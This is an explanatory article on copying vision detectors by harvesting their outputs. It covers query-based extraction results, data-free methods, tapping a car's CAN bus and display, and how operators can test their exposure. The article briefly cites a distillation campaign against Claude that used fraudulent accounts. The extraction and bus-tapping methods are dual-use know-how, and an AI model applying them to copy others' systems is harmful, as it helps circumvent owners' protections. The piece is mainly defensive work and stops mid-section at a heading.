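# Copying a perception system by harvesting its outputs, and how operators try to prevent it

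## Perception systems, their labels and what it means to copy one

A perception system is software that turns data from cameras and other sensors into a description of what is present and where. Cars use these systems to brake for pedestrians and keep to a lane, and factories use them to inspect parts. Developers train perception systems on images paired with correct descriptions, so anyone who gathers enough of these pairs from a working product can build a rival without paying people to label images. The company that builds, supplies or runs the system, called the operator, usually wants to prevent this. The party that gathers the outputs, lawfully or not, is the harvester, and the model it trains on them is the substitute model.

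### From camera frame to list of objects

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes four stages of perception in a vehicle. Sensors capture images, distances and speeds. Software then filters, synchronises and calibrates the raw data, and may fuse data from several sensors into one picture. Machine-learning models detect, classify, locate and track objects. Finally, the system exports a structured list of objects with positions, velocities and class labels, which the planning and control software needs to steer and brake. Gupta and Passerone count these outputs among the assets that need protection, along with the models and training data.

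The part that matters most for copying is the object detector, a model that takes an image and returns a list of objects. Koda and Morikawa (2024), in *Bounding-box Watermarking*, write its output as a set with one entry per object, each entry holding a class and a box. Many detectors add a confidence score, and the full output for an image x is then

f(x) = { (c₁, b₁, s₁), (c₂, b₂, s₂), …, (cₙ, bₙ, sₙ) }

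Here c is the class, for example "pedestrian". The box b is four numbers that give the centre, width and height of a rectangle. The score s is the model's confidence in the detection, from 0 to 1. The number of entries n varies from image to image and is zero for an empty road. A frame with one person might produce the single entry (pedestrian, (412, 260, 38, 96), 0.91).

This list is a filtered version of what the network computes. A detector typically produces many overlapping boxes for the same object. A routine called non-maximum suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box and drops its near-duplicates, so an outsider doesn't receive them.

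### What labels cost, and how one model can supply them to another

To train a detector in the ordinary way, a developer needs images in which people have drawn a box around every relevant object and labeled it. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) estimate that each box takes 7 seconds of work, or costs $0.036 at one of the cheapest annotation services. They apply these rates to *BDD100K* (2018), a set of US driving images published by Yu, Chen and colleagues. Its 70,000 training images contain about 1.29 million boxes, which would take 2,502 hours to label or cost about $46,000. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) gives much higher prices of $0.10 for a simple object and up to $0.50 in complex scenes where several annotators have to agree. At those prices, the same boxes would cost between $129,000 and $643,000, and none of these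 estimates includes the driving needed to collect the images.

This is not much money for a large car maker, but freely available vision-language models are an even cheaper source of labels. Griffin and colleagues used them to label the same 70,000 images in about 19 minutes, for 29 cents of computing. The labels were mediocre. On a score that accounts for both missed objects and false detections, where 1 means perfect agreement with human annotators, the best setting reached 0.499 on the driving images, compared with 0.785 on a set of everyday web photographs. The outputs of a specialised driving system are therefore worth harvesting to the extent that they are better than labels that cost almost nothing.

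Training one model on another's outputs is an established technique called distillation. In the version that *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) made popular, a large "teacher" model assigns a probability to every class and a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce those probabilities. An output of 70% van, 25% truck and 5% bus carries more information than the word "van" alone because it also shows which classes resemble each other. Companies routinely distil their own models to get cheaper versions, but competitors can also distil them without permission. The best-documented case involves language models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three rival laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

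A harvester's training objective fits on one line:

minimise over θ:  (1/N) · Σᵢ L( g(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ) )

The xᵢ are the N images that the harvester has collected, and f(xᵢ) is the list that the operator's system returned for each. The substitute model is g, and θ stands for its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The loss L measures how far the substitute's list is from the operator's. In a typical detector, it adds up errors in the position of the box, the class and whether there is an object. Training changes θ step by step until the average loss stops falling. If human labels replace f(xᵢ), the formula describes ordinary supervised training, which is why harvested outputs work so easily with existing software.

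Much of the research on distilling detectors is of little use to a harvester. Many of the methods that Golizadeh, Golizadeh and colleagues (2025) review in *Architectural Insights into Knowledge Distillation for Object Detection* train the student to match the teacher's intermediate computations, which an outsider can't access. An outsider can't easily compare raw scores either, because non-maximum suppression has already removed most of the boxes, as Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *MEAOD*. The substitute has to train with its own standard loss and treat the operator's list of boxes as correct, so it also learns from the list's mistakes. Li and colleagues find two kinds of mistake: boxes around background, and objects with no box.

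### Copying behaviour is different from stealing files

Model extraction means training a substitute to imitate a model using only the model's inputs and outputs. This is different from stealing the parameter file from a developer's server or a car's computer. *Input threats*, guidance from the software security foundation OWASP, lists copying a model through use separately from direct leaks during development or operation. The two also require different defences, because encryption and access control protect a file but cannot hide outputs that the product must deliver to be useful.

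The result also differs, because an extracted model is a new network that behaves like the old one, and nobody can work back from behaviour to the exact original parameters. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why. In a common type of network, one can multiply everything that flows into a neuron by 2 and divide everything that flows out of it by 2 without changing any output, so countless sets of parameters produce identical behaviour. The same team did recover a network with equivalent parameters from its outputs, but that network, unlike a road detector, had only two layers and returned its answers at very high numerical precision.

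Official usage is looser. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines model extraction as obtaining information about a model's architecture and parameters by submitting queries, but it also lists measuring a chip's electromagnetic emissions among the methods. An operator whose hardware sits in customers' garages has to consider such measurements, but as a hardware security problem.

### Overlap and mean average precision

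How good a copy is depends on how detectors are scored, and a detector can identify an object's class correctly but put the box in the wrong place. The standard measure of location accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a car is 100 × 100 pixels, and the detector returns a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. This detection counts as correct at the usual threshold of 0.5, but as a false alarm at a stricter threshold of 0.75.

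Mean average precision (mAP) builds on that verdict. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, set out the calculation. One sorts the detections of a class by confidence and, going down the list, keeps track of precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Take a test set with four cars in it, for which the detector returns four boxes:

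| Confidence | Correct at IoU 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes (the shifted box) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each newly found car adds 0.25 of recall, which is multiplied by the precision at that point, so the average precision for cars is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. The fourth car, which the detector missed, adds nothing. If the same detector scores 0.51 on pedestrians, its mAP over the two classes is 0.60. If the threshold is raised to 0.75 and the other two correct boxes fit almost exactly, the shifted box becomes an error and the average precision for cars drops from 0.69 to 0.38.

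A published mAP therefore means little without its threshold. Griffin and colleagues report 0.756 for a small detector at a threshold of 0.5, but 0.549 for the same detector on the same images when averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. An averaged score near 0.6 can be excellent. On COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday scenes that uses the averaged version, the largest model in *GTR* (2026) reaches 59.4 out of 100, the top score in that paper's comparison of real-time detectors.

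### An accurate copy and a faithful one

A harvester may want a substitute that gives correct answers, or one that gives the same answers as the original. Jagielski and colleagues call these goals accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the substitute's answer matches the truth, and fidelity is the share in which it matches the original's answer, errors included. The two can differ when the original makes mistakes. If both models classify the same 100 objects and each gets 90 right, both have an accuracy of 90%, but fidelity is 100% if they make the same ten errors and 80% if they have no misclassified object in common.

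A commercial rival wants an accurate copy, preferably without the original's errors. Fidelity matters more to someone rehearsing an attack, such as finding a sticker that makes the original overlook a stop sign, because a trick that works on a faithful copy is more likely to work on the original. Fidelity is also harder to achieve. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copy agreed with the original in at most 93.4% of cases, even though the attacker had the complete training data and training settings.

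These definitions come from work on classifiers, which give one answer per image. For detectors, one must first decide when two boxes refer to the same object. Koda and Morikawa require the same class and an IoU above a set threshold. One can also compute mAP with the operator's outputs in place of human labels, so that it measures fidelity rather than accuracy.

### Choosing the images, or recording what comes

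Harvesters differ in how much control they have over the inputs. With chosen queries, the harvester selects images and submits them, typically through an online interface. This case falls under NIST's glossary term *query access*, the ability to send queries to a trained model and get predictions back. Choosing the images lets the harvester use a limited query budget, the number of images it can have labelled, on those that improve the substitute most. Submitting them also leaves a record with the operator, since each query arrives at its server from some account.

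Passive observation means recording the system's outputs in ordinary use, for example from a dashboard screen or from the wiring that connects a car's computers. The harvester cannot choose the scenes, and a week of motorway driving may contain no cyclists. The objective above also needs each image xᵢ as well as the list f(xᵢ). A harvester who chooses the queries already has the images, but one who can read only the lists must film the scene with another camera and match its images to the lists. The advantage of passive observation is that the operator may never learn that anyone was recording.

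Full outputs include confidence scores, while bare labels give only class and box, which is what Koda and Morikawa assume an interface returns. Scores help a harvester, but findings on classifiers should not be assumed to apply unchanged to detectors. A classifier can return a probability for every class, which is what makes distillation so efficient. A detector often returns one score per box, and Li and colleagues use it mainly to discard doubtful boxes before training. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on attacks and defences, reports that in some cases attackers have built almost identical copies from labels alone.

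### An invented car, and the operator's task

As a worked example, an invented car has a front camera that feeds a detector with 10 classes. The detector processes 30 frames a second and finds an average of 8 objects in each. The class count and frame rate match BDD100K. Eight objects is a middling figure, since the average is about 6 boxes per frame in KITTI's tracking videos, about 10 in BDD100K's tracking videos and about 18 in BDD100K's still images.

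This car produces 240 labelled boxes a second, or 864,000 an hour. Human annotators would charge about $31,000 for that many at $0.036 a box, but this greatly overstates the data's value because consecutive frames are almost identical. Yu and colleagues labelled only one frame from each 40-second clip for their detection data. A harvester who keeps frames at that rate gets 90 images and 720 boxes from an hour of driving, worth about $26. Matching the 70,000 training images of BDD100K would take about 780 hours of driving, which is more than a year for one car driven two hours a day, or one long working day for a fleet of a hundred.

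The operator of such a car first has to find every interface, screen, cable and log file where outputs can be read, and check whether the images are available there too. The operator then estimates what a copy would cost through each channel. A channel that yields labels at a higher price than an annotation service needs little protection. Using this estimate, the operator can remove output detail that customers do not use, and then watch the remaining channels for signs of harvesting. NIST warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around both query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. The operator therefore also marks the outputs, so that copied data, or a model trained on it, can be recognised after the other measures have failed. Contract and law come last because a claim against a harvester needs the evidence from monitoring and marking, although the contract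 terms have to be in place before the first customer gets access.

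## Copying a detector by sending it chosen images

To test model extraction, researchers gather images, have the target model label them, train a substitute on the labelled images, and compare the two models on images that neither has seen. An operator can run the same test on its own system. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found 97 papers with methods for copying a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 attack image classifiers, and the work on other kinds of model, including object detectors, is scattered.

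### Classifiers copied with unrelated photographs

The usual form of the test dates from 2019, when Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz copied four classifiers in *Knockoff Nets*. These recognised, respectively, 256 kinds of everyday object, 200 bird species, 67 kinds of indoor scene and 5 stages of diabetic eye disease. The simulated harvester did not know the training images, the network design or what the output classes meant. It sent the target random photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million images, and recorded the probabilities that the target returned for each. It then trained a network, pre-trained on ImageNet, to reproduce those probabilities.

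With 60,000 queries, the copies reached 82% to 96% of the targets' accuracy. The bird classifier scored 76.5% and its copy 68.0%, although only 1% of the bird species had a matching category in ImageNet. The classifier assigns a probability to each of its 200 species even when a photograph is of something else, and thousands of these answers show how it tells the species apart.

Orekondy and colleagues also had the harvester use the target's replies to learn which image categories to draw from next. This helped greatly when the pool of 2.2 million images included the target's own training images. The copy of the bird model reached 68.3% after 10,000 queries, while random drawing needed 60,000 to reach the same level. The gain was mostly small when the images were unrelated to the target's training images.

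The team then copied a commercial service that returns attributes of faces. Such services charged $1 to $2 per 1,000 images, and about $30 bought enough labels to train copies that reached 76% to 82% of the service's score. The team had no access to the service's test data, so it built test sets from the service's own answers on about 5,000 images and screened them by hand. Because the service's answers were the reference, the percentages are closer to a measure of fidelity than of accuracy.

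These results depend on favourable conditions. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) re-examined the attack and notes that the service must return a complete set of probabilities and that the harvester starts from a public pre-trained network. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the re-examination also found that the copy can have a different architecture from the target, but only if both started from pre-trained networks. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports that a copy trained from scratch does better against a target also trained from scratch than against a pre-trained one.

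### Why detectors are harder to copy

A bird classifier given a picture of a teapot still spreads its probabilities over 200 species, but a road detector returns an empty list, which wastes the query. The face service behaved the same way as the detector, so Orekondy and colleagues sent it only pictures of faces. Someone harvesting a detector therefore needs images from the target's domain, varied enough to cover what the target can recognise. *Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2024) uses this unusually broad coverage to spot harvesters.

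Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *SODM*, applied the Knockoff procedure to a detector. After 35,780 queries with public photographs, the copy had an mAP of 0.073, or 14% of the target's score.

Even with suitable images, a detector's outputs are awkward to train on. The number of objects varies from image to image, so a harvester cannot know in advance how many labels a query will return. The copy must also learn each object's position as well as its class.

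Objects that the operator's detector misses harm the copy more than objects it assigns to the wrong class. Detectors in the YOLO family, which predict all boxes in a single pass, learn from the whole image during training and treat any area without a labelled box as background. Suppose the operator's detector finds 80 of 100 cyclists. The copy then receives 80 examples of cyclists and 20 examples in which a cyclist is treated as background. A harvester who looks only at the returned boxes will not see those 20 errors, because the missed cyclists have no boxes.

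Rare classes are also hard to copy. Li and colleagues give the example of traffic cones. A developer of driving systems may collect images of them on purpose, but a harvester's street images are likely to lack them. The copy then performs badly on the classes that took the operator the most effort. Because mAP gives every class equal weight, a few such classes can lower the overall score.

Methods designed for classifiers also lose some of their advantage against detectors. Li and colleagues adapted CloudLeak, a classifier attack that picks informative images, and compared it with random selection. Against one detector of everyday objects, CloudLeak did slightly worse. Its copy reached 61.0% of the target's score, compared with 62.2% for random selection. Against a road detector of the same design, CloudLeak raised the share from 70.2% to 76.6%.

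### A road detector copied with real images

Li and colleagues designed their attack, MEAOD, around these difficulties. For road scenes, they trained the target detectors on nuImages, a driving dataset from Motional, with its categories merged into 10. The harvester had the BDD100K training images without their labels. In a second experiment, the targets learned 20 classes from COCO, and the harvester used photographs from VOC, an older collection of everyday scenes. In both cases, the harvester knew the list of classes and received boxes, classes and confidence scores. It could send 10,000 images, 6,000 from its own collection and 4,000 from web searches.

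For the first 6,000, MEAOD uses active selection, which means that the current substitute decides which images to send next. The substitute examines every unsent image and gives it a score for uncertainty. The harvester sends the highest-scoring batch to the target, adds the answers to the training set, retrains the substitute and repeats. The score of an image x is

U(x) = Σᵢ [ oᵢ · (1 − (pᵢ₁ − pᵢ₂))² ] · [ Σⱼ (1 − IoU(bᵢ₀, bᵢⱼ)) ]

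The outer sum runs over the objects the substitute detects in the image. For object i, oᵢ is the substitute's confidence that an object is present, and pᵢ₁ and pᵢ₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes. The box bᵢ₀ is the substitute's best estimate of the object's position, and the bᵢⱼ are its other candidate boxes for the same object. The harvester can see these candidates because the substitute is its own model.

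Suppose the substitute gives an 80% probability that an object is present, with class probabilities of 0.50 for "truck" and 0.45 for "van". The first bracket is 0.8 × 0.95² = 0.72. If two other candidate boxes overlap the best one with an IoU of 0.9 and 0.6, the second bracket is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and the object adds 0.36 to the image's score. A plain car with class probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03 and the same boxes would add only 0.003. The formula favours crowded images with objects that the substitute cannot classify or locate confidently, but an object that the substitute misses completely adds nothing to the score.

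The other 4,000 images make up for some of this. The harvester counts how often each class appears in the answers so far and searches the web for pictures of the rare classes. Many results are useless, so the harvester uses the substitute to screen them. It favors pictures where the substitute's average confidence that objects are present is high, and large pictures where that confidence varies widely from box to box, which suggests that some objects stand out clearly from the background.

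MEAOD then corrects the target's outputs. To remove false detections, it discards boxes below a confidence threshold, which it sets separately for each class and raises as that class becomes more common in the outputs. To add missed objects, it runs the substitute on the same image at several sizes. If the substitute finds a pedestrian in nearly the same place at every size, MEAOD adds the pedestrian to the labels even though the target did not report one. It scores each box by its lowest overlap across the sizes, so a box with best matches of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.6 scores 0.6.

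The paper summarises the result as "over 70%" at 10,000 queries. This is the copy's mAP divided by the target's mAP, both at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and both measured against human labels. It does not mean that the copy gets 70% of objects right or that it agrees with the target 70% of the time. The full results also include several figures below 70%:

| Target | Copy | Target's mAP, roads | Copy's mAP, roads | Copy ÷ target, roads | Copy ÷ target, everyday scenes |
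|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv5 | 0.719 | 0.579 | 80.5% | 71.3% |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv7 | 0.794 | 0.554 | 69.7% | 65.3% |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv5 | 0.794 | 0.576 | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | 0.742 | 0.552 | 74.4% | 64.9% |
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv7 | 0.719 | 0.543 | 75.5% | 67.9% |
| Fast R-CNN | YOLOv5 | 0.615 | 0.523 | 85.0% | 80.7% |

The worst copy has the highest percentage in the road column. Its mAP is only 0.523, but that is 85% of the mAP of its target, Fast R-CNN, which was the weakest target. The targets' mAPs range from 0.615 to 0.794, while the copies' range from 0.523 to 0.579, so in this experiment a better target hardly produced a better copy. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that knowing the target's architecture matters less than having good images to send.

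Li and colleagues also tested MEAOD with different parts switched on and off, using YOLOv5 for both target and copy. On road scenes, random selection from BDD100K gave 70.2% of the target's score. Active selection raised this to 73.6%, the web images to 79.8% and the corrected labels to 80.5%. On everyday scenes, the web images added nothing, and the corrections accounted for about half of the total gain. Adding web images to a randomly selected set lowered the score slightly in both experiments. Most of the copy's performance therefore came from having 10,000 relevant images labelled, which takes no special skill. With budgets of up to 25,000 images, the copy's share of the target's score rose further but levelled off at about 86%.

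BDD100K comes with human labels that anyone can download, but MEAOD ignores them. Li and colleagues compare their copy with copies made using other selection methods, but not with a detector trained on the same images and their human labels. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much the harvester gained from the target and how much from the images.

### Detectors copied with generated images

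A harvester without suitable images can try to generate them. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Imitated Detectors*, using a text-to-image model and a few real photographs. Li and colleagues knew of no other attack on detectors before their own. They criticise the earlier paper's synthetic images for lacking backgrounds, and argue that this limits how much a harvester can learn from the target's answers, particularly about real-world scenes.

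Zhang and colleagues used a newer kind of generator and no real training photographs. Their target was RetinaNet, a detector pre-trained on COCO and then trained on 5,717 VOC images covering 20 classes. The harvester first submits pictures from the web and notes which classes the target reports with high confidence. ChatGPT turns this list into descriptions of scenes, and the image generator Stable Diffusion draws them. The harvester also makes two altered versions of the images, one with random patches erased and one with small changes calculated to confuse a detector. The target labels all three sets, and the harvester trains the substitute on the best combination.

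Zhang and colleagues compared four attacks on this target, with the target's own scores in the first row:

| Attack | Images sent | Queries | mAP at IoU 0.5 | mAP averaged over IoU 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the target) | – | – | 0.769 | 0.537 |
| Knockoff Nets | public photographs | 35,780 | 0.207 (27%) | 0.073 (14%) |
| Imitated Detectors | one quarter public photographs | 12,000 | 0.612 (80%) | 0.376 (70%) |
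| SODM | all generated | 8,993 | 0.716 (93%) | 0.429 (80%) |
| SODM with filtering | all generated | 8,390 | 0.689 (90%) | 0.416 (77%) |

Zhang and colleagues call the 93% "fidelity", but like Li's figure it is a ratio of two accuracy scores. It applies only at the lenient threshold, and drops to 80% on the averaged score, which rewards tightly fitting boxes. Both figures are for copies that used Faster R-CNN, a different architecture from the target's. A copy with the same architecture as the target reached 95% and 90%, and one based on an older design called SSD reached only 77% and 68%.

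The method takes well over the 8,993 queries counted, because a harvester who follows the procedure has the target label all three image sets before choosing among them, and each set alone has more than 9,000 images. Even 8,993 is more than the 5,717 images used to train the target.

The choice of target also helped the attack. VOC's classes are things like cars, cats and chairs, which Stable Diffusion draws well because the web has many photographs of them. The method is less of a threat to an operator whose detector looks for cracks in turbine blades. For detectors that look for ordinary road users, though, the result probably understates the present risk, since image generators have improved considerably since 2023.

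### Starting with no images at all

In data-free extraction, the harvester trains an image generator from scratch alongside the substitute, instead of using photographs or a ready-made generator. The harvester rewards the generator for producing images on which the substitute and the target disagree. These images usually look like noise, but each one exposes something the substitute hasn't learned yet.

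Sending chosen images can copy a small classifier, but it takes millions of queries. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) reached 99% of the target's accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, with 2 million queries. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in 10 classes, they reached 92% of the target's accuracy with 20 million queries, which would cost $20,000 at $1 per 1,000 images.

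Later methods need fewer queries. *CaBaGE* (2024) matches the final accuracy of earlier work with up to 75.7% fewer queries, and the harvester does not need to know how many classes the target has. *Attackers Can Do Better* describes a data-free attack that works with fewer queries than the target had training images. Ready-made image generators reduce the number further. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) used images from a diffusion model, the same type of generator as Stable Diffusion, to make a CIFAR-10 copy with 84.2% accuracy from 10,000 queries. With 200,000 queries, accuracy rose to only 87.8%.

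A harvester without real images also has trouble judging how good the copy is. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, note that the copy's accuracy rises and falls during the attack because the generator keeps changing what it produces. To pick the best moment to stop, the harvester would need realistic test images, which it is assumed not to have in this kind of attack. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the swings by training the generator differently, but they too tested only classifiers of small images.

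The evidence is much weaker for detectors. *Data-Free Model Extraction Attacks in the Context of Object Detection* (2023) extends the approach to predicting box coordinates. Its abstract reports "significant results" but gives no score or number of queries, so there is little reason to expect the method to work on a street with 18 objects. A serious obstacle is that the target returns an empty list when it finds nothing in a noise-like image, which gives the generator no information about how to improve.

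In *Data-free Knowledge Distillation for Object Detection* (2021), Chawla, Yin and colleagues trained a detector without any photographs, but they created their training images by working backwards through the original network, which requires its parameter file. Someone who has that file doesn't need to copy the model through its outputs.

Newer results for detectors are scarce. In their 2026 review, Gupta and Passerone list copying by queries among the attacks on vehicle vision, along with reverse engineering and unauthorised access to model files. The 2025 methods described above were all tested on classifiers, and MEAOD and SODM remain the most informative tests on detectors.

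### Running the test on one's own detector

An operator should first write down what kind of harvester the test simulates. Oliynyk and colleagues found that few papers do this explicitly and that some test different assumptions from the ones they state. As a result, only a small fraction of the published attacks can be compared. Their scheme for describing a harvester covers its images, the detail in the outputs it receives, its knowledge of the target's architecture, its number of queries and its goal. They also say that researchers have overlooked the advantage of starting from a pre-trained model. For a road detector, a reasonable choice would be public driving images, no knowledge of the architecture, the best pre-trained detector available for download, and query limits of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images.

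The test should use the same interface as customers, so that its labels reflect the thresholds, rounding and missing boxes a harvester would encounter. The test is also worth repeating with generated images and, as a worst case, with images from the operator's own cameras. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) simulates the worst case by using 60% of each dataset to train the target, 20% for the attack and 20% for the final comparison. The comparison images must play no part in training or in deciding when to stop it, or the copy will look better than a real harvester could make it. The computing needed is modest. Li and colleagues trained each road copy in about 28 hours on two consumer graphics cards.

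Training two more substitutes on the same images, one with human labels and the other with labels from a free vision-language model, as in the experiment by Griffin and colleagues, makes the result much easier to interpret. If the harvested labels produce a detector about as good as the human ones do, they can replace an annotation team. If they do no better than the free labels, a harvester gains little by collecting them. These comparisons don't account for the expense of harvesting.

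The operator should report mAP for each class, both at a threshold of 0.5 and averaged over stricter thresholds, and give the scores in absolute terms and relative to the target. A copy that scores 75% overall may be nearly perfect on cars and useless on cyclists. Per-class scores matter because a harvester may want only a few classes, and Li and colleagues found that copies do better when limited to the most common ones.

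None of these scores measures fidelity. To measure it, the operator can match the two models' boxes by class and overlap, as Koda and Morikawa do. Suppose the original returns 1,000 boxes on the test images, the copy returns 900, and 720 of them match. The copy then reproduces 72% of the original's boxes, and 80% of the copy's boxes match one of the original's. Mistakes that both models make are worth counting separately, because a copy that repeats the original's false alarms has learned more from it than the correct answers.

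Someone can use a copy to prepare attacks on the original. The relevant measure of this risk is transferability, the share of altered images that fool the original among those that fool the copy. Transferability can keep rising after the copy's accuracy has levelled off. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with diffusion images, 20 times as many queries added less than 4 points of accuracy but raised the success rate of these attacks from 69% to 99%.

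Existing tools cover only part of this work. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, includes Knockoff Nets, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* uses it to attack classifiers. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) mentions ML-Doctor, a framework for assessing how exposed a model is to extraction. Bosch's AIShield sells such tests, but its *Object Detection* documentation describes the version for detectors as early access with limited functionality. That version also requires the model file, which some operators will be reluctant to hand over.

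A test with few queries can be too reassuring. A sample report from AIShield covers a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. After 500 queries, the copy had 58% of the target's IoU, and the report rated the risk as low and recommended no defence. Those queries would cost at most a dollar at the prices Orekondy and colleagues quote. MEAOD's copies were still improving well beyond 5,000 queries, so a copy that reaches more than half the target's IoU with 500 is a reason to repeat the test with more queries.

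A poor copy shows only that this attack failed with this budget and these images. A good copy is firmer evidence, since anyone with the same means could make one.

### From laboratory targets to commercial systems

The detectors in these experiments were ordinary research models, each a single network trained on a public dataset (about 60,000 images for the road targets) to label still images. Commercial driving systems may combine several cameras with radar and track objects from frame to frame. Such a system may label a still photograph from someone else's camera less accurately than a YOLO model would, or not at all. The harvester may also not know which classes the system recognises.

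Other differences favour the harvester. The detector experiments stopped at a few tens of thousands of queries, whereas the campaigns Anthropic described against its language model ran to 16 million exchanges. A company that already builds vehicles has its own road images, which are probably closer to the target's domain than BDD100K is to nuImages. Its engineers can also improve a mediocre copy with a modest amount of human labelling, which none of the three detector attacks includes.

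The face service is the only commercial system among the targets described here. It shows that copying can work outside the laboratory when a service accepts pictures from anyone who pays. Detectors sold through online interfaces are exposed in the same way. A car normally has no way to upload a picture, so a harvester who wants to choose the images has to show them to the camera or remove the computer and feed them in directly.

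## Copying by watching a system in use

A harvester who cannot upload pictures to a car can still drive it and record its perception system's outputs. Researchers have studied such passive observation far less than extraction through chosen queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) defines data-driven extraction as systematic querying with selected or generated inputs, which excludes passive observation.

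### Where a vehicle's outputs appear

A vehicle's outputs appear in several places, which differ in how much detail they show and who can access them. The table describes a typical car, and individual models vary.

| Output channel | What it shows | Precision | Who can record it | Matching camera image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard display | Lane lines and some detected objects | Limited by screen resolution and refresh rate | Anyone in the car | Usually not |
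| CAN bus | Lane position, distance and speed of selected objects | Numbers in fixed steps | Anyone who can reach the wiring or diagnostic port | No |
| Automotive Ethernet | Up to the full object list | Full | Someone who taps the right cable | Sometimes |
| Messages to other vehicles | Map position and speed of detected objects | Limited by satellite positioning | Any receiver in range | No |
| Supplier interface | Full object list, often with scores | Full | The car maker and its engineering partners | Often, during development |
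| Visible behaviour | Braking, steering, distance kept | Indirect | Anyone on the road | No |

The display is the easiest of these to reach. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* section of Tesla's Model S owner's manual describes a picture of the surroundings that includes the roadway and detected vehicles, pedestrians, curbs and bicyclists. A harvester can film this picture with one camera and the road with another. But the picture is a drawing, so the harvester has to work out where each object was on the road, and then where it should appear in the road video. If the screen shows 80 metres of road over 400 pixels, each pixel covers 20 centimetres on average, and more in the distance if the view is in perspective. An object's class is much easier to read from the drawing than its position. The patent application *Vehicle Data Protection* (2023) also mentions displays with bounding boxes.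 A display that drew them over live video would give a harvester the image and the label together.

A car's computers exchange messages over a data bus. The most common type is the Controller Area Network (CAN), a pair of wires that many control units share. Every unit receives every message, so one tap picks up all the traffic on that bus. A classic CAN message carries up to 8 bytes, which is enough for the class, box and score of one object. The invented car's 240 boxes a second would take up about 3% of a bus that runs at 1 million bits a second. Camera images don't travel over this bus because it is too slow. One uncompressed colour image of 1280 × 720 pixels would take at least 38 seconds to send. In practice, a CAN bus mostly carries what other control units need, such as the position of the lane for steering and the distance to the car ahead for cruise control.

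Recording a CAN bus takes little equipment. For *OpenLKA*, Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) rented cars at Tampa airport to study how well lane-keeping systems work. They mounted a Comma Three-X, an aftermarket driver-assistance kit with its own camera, behind each windscreen and set it to read the bus without controlling the car. They collected over 130 hours of synchronised bus messages and video from 15 models. To work out what the bits meant, they started from message definitions published by an open-source project and checked them against their recordings. They extracted lane data but no object data from Toyotas and Hondas, and the reverse from Volkswagens and Kias. They also gathered more than 1,300 driving segments from over 280 drivers around the world who use the same kit, so a harvester doesn't need to own the cars.

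Automotive Ethernet is much faster, at 100 million to 10 billion bits a second, and can carry full object lists as well as compressed video. A switch forwards most messages only to the unit they are addressed to, so a harvester has to find the right cable. On either network, the harvester can read the messages only if the operator has not encrypted them.

Some vehicles can broadcast the objects they detect to other vehicles and roadside equipment, for example to warn of a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. The operator can't restrict these messages to people it knows, because they are intended for strangers. But anyone using them to copy the system has to supply their own images, which show the scene from a different position.

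The most complete outputs pass between companies. A supplier that sells a camera system to a car maker has to document its output format, and the car maker's engineers test the system on recorded drives, so they may have both the object lists and the synchronised images. A customer can later become a competitor. Reuters' *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye* (2016) describes the split between Tesla and its supplier Mobileye, whose vision system Tesla replaced with its own. Car makers also have complaints about who gets the data. According to Autocar's *How Mobileye persuaded Porsche to go hands-free*, the head of Volkswagen's software division said unhappiness with the Mobileye contract, and with the use of data from Volkswagen's cars, was a big reason for creating the division.

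The car's visible behaviour reveals the least about its detector. When a car brakes for a pedestrian, an onlooker can tell that something made it brake, but not what class or bounding box the detector assigned. The onlooker also learns nothing about other objects the car detected but had no reason to react to. The driver or a radar sensor, rather than the detector, may have caused the braking.

### Matching each label to its image

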